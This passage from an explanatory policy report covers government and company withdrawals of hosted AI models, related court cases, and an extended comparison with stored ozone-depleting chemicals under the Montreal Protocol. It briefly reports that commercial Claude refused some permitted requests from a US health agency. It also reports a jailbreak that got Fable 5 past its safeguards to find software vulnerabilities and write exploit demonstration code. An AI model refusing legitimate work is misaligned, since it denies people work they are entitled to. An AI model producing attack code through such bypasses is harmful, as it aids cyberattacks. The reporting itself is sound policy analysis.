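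On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law. It argued that datasets are valuable because they are secret, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that xAI's claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The First Amendment protects free speech, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes.

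The trade-secret claim resembles the reliance argument that owners of old power plants made. It is strongest for data that a company collected before Newsom signed the law in September 2024, when the company had less reason to expect compulsory disclosure. After that, the company knew what it would have to publish.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free-speech rights or was otherwise unconstitutional. Loring (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, because xAI had asked for emergency relief and had to meet a demanding standard.

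xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs to know more about how these systems work (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a background page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year. It added that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

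## Hosted models withdrawn from their users

In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 90 minutes to cut foreign users off from its two newest models. Earlier that year the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first without notice and then with 15 days' notice.

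### The shut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal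 and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, and that evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. The company's other models stayed online, and customers could switch to those or to a competitor's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

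A host may know little about the person using an account, so if a rule restricts a model for only some users, the host has to identify them or cut off everyone. A legislature that wants only those users cut off would have to give hosts time to build identity checks, which cost money and reduce privacy.

### Whether access to a model is an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department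 has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

Lutnick's order had a legal basis only if the models counted as controlled technology and letting a foreigner use them over the internet counted as exporting or releasing them. He cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

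Both steps are open to objection, and the second is the weaker. A user of Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the host's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that "release" has traditionally meant handing over something that reveals the technology, such as source code. It adds that Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access was not enough. The department also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The military-intelligence regulation covers particular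 countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

Commerce could reply that access lets the technology leak, because foreign laboratories can use it for distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's release an export.

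In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of a model's answers might fit that definition if they help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they are plainly released, since the user receives them. But this argument supports a ban only on dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers.

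### The disputed flaw and the return of access

The two sides disagreed about that. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

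Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In later tests, it found that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the shut-off did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it named the models so that others could repeat the comparison. The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

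In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for acting quickly. If officials believe that foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities, they can stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This makes more sense for a hosted model than for most products, because the owner can turn it back on if officials were wrong. However, a mistaken shut-off still harms people who need the model in the meantime. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, points out that those people included defenders against cyberattacks. By 15 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

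Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that there were "appropriate safeguards" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. He listed the permitted organisations in an annex and allowed their foreign employees to use the model too. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

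In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The company said the classifier blocked the technique over 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report serious misuse.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked about criteria on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.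 If so, an order against one host would mainly move users to models that the government could not switch off.

At least one customer, an American legal-technology company called Legion LegalTech that has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later.

### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems

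The US government's dispute with Anthropic had begun months before, over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would use deadly force without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

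Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that there were many other suppliers, and that none would hold a veto over the department. This account, most of which neither side disputes, comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

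On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made 2 September the final deadline.

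This was a removal order, which US agencies have also used against the Chinese company DeepSeek. Switching off a hosted model takes minutes, but an organisation that has built the model into its work needs much longer to replace it. Defence contractors had integrated Claude into some products they supplied to the government and had used it to create others. The law firm Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors to start by listing where they used Anthropic's technology, in commercial work as well as federal contracts.

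It was unclear how much contractors had to give up. Hegseth's announcement covered all business with Anthropic, but in court government lawyers described a much narrower rule, under which contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On that reading, the order removed Claude but did not require contractors to remove anything it had helped to write.

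Contractors may still go further than the law requires, because losing a defence contract would cost most of them far more than changing their software. After the government won on appeal, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, as summarised in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A vague order backed by a powerful customer can therefore reduce use more than a precise one, though it also penalises uses that nobody has found dangerous.

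### How the courts divided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk under two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of the designations in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no hearing beforehand and had misapplied the statute. She also held that the law did not permit Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with the company.

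Her reasoning partly concerned how much control a supplier keeps. The department had argued that Anthropic might interfere with a model the military was already using. But the military used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see how the department used it and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

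Trust in the supplier could still matter even if it had no remote access. The supplier decides how to train the next version and which requests that version will refuse, and a customer cannot easily discover these choices by inspecting the weights. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of bad faith. Joel Thayer (2026) makes the government's case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

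That argument is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a threat. In February Hegseth had considered using emergency powers to compel the company to keep supplying Claude, and the department kept negotiating with it after the designation. Anthropic also pointed to the six-month phase-out, during which the military would depend on a supposedly dangerous product. The phase-out fits poorly with a fear of imminent sabotage, though it does not prove that the danger was invented, because sudden removal can also be dangerous.

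The case in Washington went the other way. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems by staff or contractors was a national-security risk covered by the statute. He also found no constitutional violation.

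The ruling allows the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not restore the wider ban that Lin struck down. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

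Companies also withdraw models for their own reasons, and users have no public authority to appeal to when they do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu and moved its users to GPT-5. Many complained, some because they had built working routines around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmer style of conversation. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

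On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then GPT-5.2 had become the main model. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on more widely used models. Developers could still pay to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API for the time being.

OpenAI did not say how many people this was, but 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. The percentage understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who had a choice, because free users could no longer select it. If, say, 5% of users were paying subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

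The figure also cannot be used to estimate how quickly people give up an old model voluntarily. The stock-and-flow model assumes that each holder decides when to stop, but OpenAI had moved most of the users itself in a single day. A host can shrink an installed base by changing the default, and then cite low use as a reason to withdraw the model.

Families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, which was an argument for withdrawing the model sooner. A model can harm users who are deeply attached to it and would find it painful to lose, so a longer transition period is not always kinder. But OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without warning, then reversed the decision largely because paying customers objected, and users of a less popular product would have had less influence.

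### Orders to delete a model

A company that withdraws a model normally keeps the weights, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could restore theirs. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, required the company to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs and to confirm this under oath. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar duty on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete models developed from its customers' images. Deleting only the data would let a company keep the benefit of breaking the law, because a trained model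 keeps working without it. These orders depend on the company knowing who has copies. If Everalbum had published its weights, the order would have removed the company's own copy but not those other people had downloaded.

### What customers pay for depending on a host

An owner's control over a hosted model lets it restore the model or repair its safeguards, but it also means customers can lose access through decisions they have no part in. Commerce imposed and lifted the June order through private letters to Anthropic, without consulting the businesses that had paid for access. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts provide credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, but neither remedy covers the 18-day interruption. The firm recommends that contracts specify who bears the cost of a government shut-off, and it recommends using suppliers that can demonstrate a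 working substitute.

In a hypothetical example, a company earns 10 a day more by using the best hosted model than by running an open-weight one on its own machines. If the hosted model is shut off and the company has no substitute ready, it loses 200 a day, so an 18-day shut-off costs 3,600, nearly the whole year's advantage of 3,650. With a tested substitute, the loss might be 20 a day, or 360 in total, and the hosted model is still clearly the better choice unless shut-offs are very frequent. Most of the cost of depending on a hosted model therefore comes from being unprepared, and a transition period of even a few weeks would reduce that cost.

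Some customers may prefer to hold their own copy of a model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how suppliers used the June order in their marketing. The day after the shut-off, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order, but Z.ai must have trained its model well before then, so the order can have affected little beyond the model's marketing.

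The broader argument that foreign governments and companies will now see dependence on American AI as a risk is plausible, but a few announcements made within weeks are not enough to establish how many customers switched. Any customers who did move to open-weight models are also beyond the reach of the next order to a host. If a government uses its power over hosted models often, or without explaining why, that power may apply to a shrinking share of AI use.

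## Stored ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, cut off the supply of certain chemicals but placed few restrictions on equipment that already contained them. It limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country's consumption can therefore fall to zero while its refrigerators are still full of the chemical. Owners could keep their equipment, and the treaty does not prohibit leaks from it.

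The best-known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants and to make insulating foam. Related chemicals called halons put out fires. When CFCs and halons escape, they rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. All countries agreed to end nearly all production of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010.

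A bank is the amount of a restricted chemical still held in equipment, products or storage after production has ended. In the 1970s most CFCs went into spray cans and solvents and escaped almost at once, so little built up. Manufacturers later used CFCs in products that hold the gas in. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimates that up to 90% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced in the 1990s went into banks.

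### How a bank shrinks

A simple equation tracks a bank from one year to the next:

B(t+1) = B(t) + F(t) − r·B(t) − D(t)

B(t) is the bank at the start of year t, and F(t) is the amount newly filled into products that year. The fraction r of the bank leaks, and D(t) is the amount that somebody collects and destroys. In this invented example, a country bans new filling from year 2 and destroys 200 tonnes in year 3:

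| Year | Bank at start (tonnes) | New filling | Leakage (10%) | Destruction | Bank at end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 900 | 0 | 90 | 200 | 610 |

In year 2 the country emits as much as it did before the ban. If it never destroyed anything, the 900 tonnes left at the end of that year would all leak eventually, with 90 tonnes escaping in year 3, 81 in year 4, and so on. A lower leakage rate would spread the same 900 tonnes over a longer period. Waiting also leaves less to collect. After ten years of 10% leakage, only about 35% of a bank remains.

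The equation resembles the stock-and-flow model for AI models, but the harm arises differently. An AI model can do harm as long as somebody runs it, whereas a chemical damages the ozone layer only if it escapes from the equipment.

### How large the banks are

Researchers cannot directly measure the amount of CFCs in the world's walls and refrigerators, so they estimate it. One method, called top-down, subtracts total emissions from total production. Researchers calculate the emissions from the gas's concentration in the air and how long it survives there.

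This method subtracts one large number from another, so a small error in either can greatly change the result. If factories made 1,000 tonnes and 900 have escaped, the bank is 100 tonnes, but if they made 1,050, it is 150. For CFC-11, Lickley and colleagues found that raising the production figure by 5% made the estimated bank in 2011 about 50% larger. The estimate also depends on the assumed lifetime of the gas in the air. A lifetime of 45 years implies past emissions so large that the bank was empty by 2010, while an average lifetime of about 63 years implies that nearly a million tonnes remained.

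The bottom-up method estimates banks from sales records and typical leakage rates for each kind of product. Its estimates were much larger than those from the top-down method, so international assessments in the early 2000s had two conflicting sets of figures.

Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. They began with a range of plausible values for production, immediate losses and yearly leakage, and used a version of the bank equation to calculate the emissions from each combination. They then used a Bayesian method to revise these initial estimates, giving more weight to combinations that matched the emissions inferred from measurements of the air. The results were much closer to the bottom-up figures. They suggested that total CFC-11 production had been about 13% higher than assumed in earlier assessments, and that a substantial bank of CFC-12 remained, although it was considered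 exhausted in the 2018 international assessment.

The study then compared three futures. The date of Antarctic ozone recovery here is the year when ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine over the Antarctic fall below their 1980 level. The warming effect is that of all CFC emissions between 2000 and 2100, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century.

| What happens to the CFC banks | Antarctic ozone recovery | Warming effect (billion tonnes of CO2) |
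|---|---|---|
| Left to leak | 2080 | 34 |
| Complete destruction in 2020 | 2074 | 25 |
| Complete destruction in 2000 | 2067 | 0 |

Destroying all the stored chemicals in 2020 would have prevented emissions equivalent to about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the roughly 7 billion that the European Union had pledged to cut by 2030. The failure to destroy them in 2000 had already allowed emissions nearly three times as large as that 9 billion. These figures are upper limits on what collection could achieve, because complete destruction is unrealistic.

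The stored chemicals slow the recovery of the ozone layer but do not prevent it. According to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect the layer to recover later this century.

In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who included some of the researchers from the 2020 study, estimated the lifetimes together with the banks instead of assuming them. They found that the gases probably break down faster than the recommended values imply, so emissions would have to have been larger to produce the concentrations in the air. Emissions from banks were also falling faster than total emissions, so old equipment could explain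 less of the total. They estimated these unexpected emissions at about 23,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 and 18,000 of CFC-12 for 2014 to 2016. The 2020 study had explained CFC-12 without any significant unexpected source.

### Recycling, leak checks and destruction

Some uses depend on the bank of stored chemicals. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, and airlines rely on gas recovered from older equipment. Recycling lets them fill new extinguishers without new production, but the gas stays in the bank and may still leak.

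Countries are now worried about running out of halon 1301. The UN Environment Programme's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) lists several reasons: continued demand, difficulty in shipping recovered halon across borders, and users of another halon switching to halon 1301. Some owners also destroy it to earn carbon credits, certificates that other companies buy to offset emissions. The countries encouraged one another to reconsider trade restrictions on recovered halon. The UN's aviation agency is preparing a new date after which new aircraft designs must use a replacement. At least one candidate for cargo compartments may soon be ready, but a rule for new designs would leave aircraft of existing designs dependent on halon for as long as they fly.

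Leak checks lower the leakage rate r, but this only postpones emissions unless somebody later collects the gas. Suppose a cooling system starts with 100 kg, loses 10% of the remaining gas each year, and is never refilled. After ten years, a technician can recover about 35 kg. If regular checks and repairs halve the leakage rate, about 60 kg is left. If the technician then lets the gas escape, most of the benefit is lost.

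Many countries prohibit venting refrigerant, but inspectors can hardly check every repair or scrapped refrigerator. According to *Lifecycle Refrigerant Management*, an article on climate policy, technicians usually lose money by following the rules, because recovery takes time and special equipment and the market for recovered gas is limited.

A payment for destruction can cover that loss, but the cost per kilogram varies widely. In an invented example, emptying a large industrial cooling system costs 200 and yields 100 kg, or 2 per kilogram. Collecting and processing a household refrigerator costs 20 and yields half a kilogram, or 40 per kilogram. Separating old foam from a demolished building costs 5,000 and yields 25 kg, or 200 per kilogram. A payment of 50 per kilogram would make collection worthwhile from the first two sources but not the third, and it would overpay the owner of the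 industrial system. If the payment exceeded the cost of making the chemical, someone might make more of it to be paid for destroying it.

Recovering the gas from foam is expensive because it sits in tiny closed cells throughout a wall or roof. A technician can pump coolant out of a machine through a valve, but has to dismantle the building to reach the foam, and breaking the foam releases gas. Installed foam also saves energy by insulating the building, so removing it early could harm the climate more than leaving it. Lickley and colleagues suggest carefully burying discarded foam in landfills instead of shredding it, because soil can break down some of the gas.

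Most of the remaining benefit would come from destroying the chemicals in foams, which are expensive to recover. CFC-11 is mainly in foams, while CFC-12 is mainly in cooling equipment. The 2020 study's figures imply that CFC-11 accounts for about two-thirds of the warming that destroying all the banks in 2020 would have prevented. By 2020, about 86% of the CFC-12 emissions expected between 2000 and 2100 had already happened, compared with 48% for CFC-11. Much of the CFC-12, which was the easiest to collect, therefore escaped while countries concentrated on ending production.

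The treaty's members have begun to pay more attention to stored chemicals. At their 2023 meeting they adopted a decision on managing refrigerants throughout their life cycle, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). This includes preventing leaks and recovering, reusing and destroying refrigerants. It also applies to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals and do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The treaty's fund for developing countries is helping 127 of them list their used or unwanted chemicals and plan how to collect and dispose of them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

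In 2025 the members asked their technical panel to estimate how much used and unwanted refrigerant exists worldwide and to identify plants that could accept it from abroad. The panel is to report to the 2027 meeting, forty years after governments signed the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members approved another destruction technology, which uses a very hot electric arc and steam, and agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029. That money also has to pay for phasing out newer chemicals, so only part of it can go to stored chemicals.

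### How air measurements exposed new production

CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere, so scientists can check the treaty's results without inspecting factories. The Associated Press (2018) reported that natural processes remove about 2% of it each year. If emissions fall as expected, its concentration should decline at a predictable rate.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Changes in air circulation could have produced some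 of the signal, and the researchers' simulations suggested that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. They still concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

The obvious alternative explanation was that the bank had started to leak faster, perhaps because owners were demolishing old buildings. Lickley and colleagues tested this by allowing for wide uncertainty in leakage, and found that old foam and equipment could explain emissions up to 2012 but not the rise afterwards. Montzka's figures imply earlier emissions of about 52,000 tonnes a year, so banks probably still supplied most of the gas even while illegal factories were operating.

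Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. After 2012, stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded larger spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The researchers used weather data to model where that air had come from. They found that annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News's *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* put this increase at 40% to 60% of the global rise.

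Air samples cannot identify a particular factory or industry. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's own investigation, which had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers. Together, the air samples and the investigation are strong evidence of new production in China, but they do not locate the source of much of the global increase. Many parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect a regional rise.

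Chinese authorities closed some illegal production sites, and emissions fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than it did before 2013. Global emissions also dropped substantially that year. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, although more than five years had passed since emissions began to rise.

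Although the illegal production has ended, the CFC-11 it left in products will continue to leak for decades. Lickley and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the new CFC-11 escaped early, while the rest, roughly 140,000 tonnes, was added to the bank stored in products.

Scientists have not always been able to tell whether emissions come from leaks of stored chemicals or from new production. Emissions of HCFC-141b, a later foam-making chemical, rose between 2017 and 2021 although reported production fell. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* discusses old appliances reaching the end of their lives and unreported production as possible causes. The regions with adequate measurements accounted for only about 30% of global emissions in 2020, and the study could not locate the source.

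Exempt uses complicate the accounts further. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks for making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. At that rate, about 700 tonnes of CFC-113 would escape each year, but Lickley and colleagues inferred emissions of roughly 7,300 tonnes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) make the argument stated in their title, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

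More stations would help separate these sources. In 2025 the treaty's members set aside $100,000 to continue assessing possible sites, but a year later they could not agree on how host countries should operate the stations.

### Comparing chemical banks with model weights

Like the Montreal Protocol, a ban on releasing new open-weight models would end new supply but leave a large stock with its holders. As with the chemicals, the best time to collect the existing models would be early, before the files spread further.

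However, a chemical bank shrinks as it does damage, because each kilogram can escape only once. A bank of 1,000 tonnes can never emit more than that unless somebody adds to it, but a model file can be run any number of times without being used up.

Destroying a chemical is also permanent. A plant can weigh the gas it receives, break it down and issue a certificate. Recovering and destroying 90% of a stored stock prevents about 90% of the emissions it would otherwise cause. One surviving copy of an AI model can replace all the deleted ones, so paying for deletion provides much less certainty than paying to destroy a tonne of CFC-11.

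Regulators can independently check countries' reports on ozone-depleting chemicals by measuring the atmosphere. They have no comparable measurement of how many copies of an AI model are on private machines, so a country could ban a model and receive reports of perfect compliance while people kept using it.

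## Chinese open-weight models: removal from US agencies and proposals for wider limits

A government can search its own computers far more easily than those of private companies and individuals. On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that runs a chatbot and publishes open-weight models. Three days later, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. Officials in Washington were soon discussing limits that would also affect private companies.

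### The order to remove DeepSeek

DHS issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 in July but disclosed it only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the text on 20 October. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes much of it.

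The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of officials examines whether a supplier or product poses a national security risk and recommends what to do. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The intelligence office issued the first order under the act in 2025, against the Swiss-based cybersecurity company Acronis.

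The DeepSeek order binds only civilian agencies, and it doesn't cover their national security systems or the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and take those companies' products off approved lists and online purchasing sites. They must also remove what they already have "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". The removal requirement covers those companies' products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

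An agency has 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception in writing. The request must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of the agency's work, and describe any other precautions the agency could take. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or rejects the request. It is unclear from the notice whether the 60 days run from 24 July or from publication, although the July date fits the wording better. The period ended on 22 September if counted from July, four weeks before the public could read the order, or ends on 19 December if counted from publication.

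DHS encourages, but does not require, agencies to take precautions until removal is complete, so it evidently expected removal to take some time. The precautions include monitoring traffic in and out of the agency, keeping more detailed logs, controlling the export of data and flagging unusual activity. Traffic monitoring can detect an employee's phone contacting DeepSeek's servers, but a copy of the weights running on an agency's own machine may send nothing out.

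The order can also affect contractors. A standard clause in federal contracts forbids contractors to supply or use a prohibited product in performing the contract, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide to the Acronis order by the law firm PilieroMazza. Contractors must also keep checking a government website for new orders. According to another guide to the Acronis order, in the National Law Review, contractors had to guess what counted as prohibited "use". A consultant who uses DeepSeek to summarise documents for a report to an agency may have broken the clause even though the agency never had a copy of DeepSeek.

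### The risks DHS cites, and the evidence of compliance

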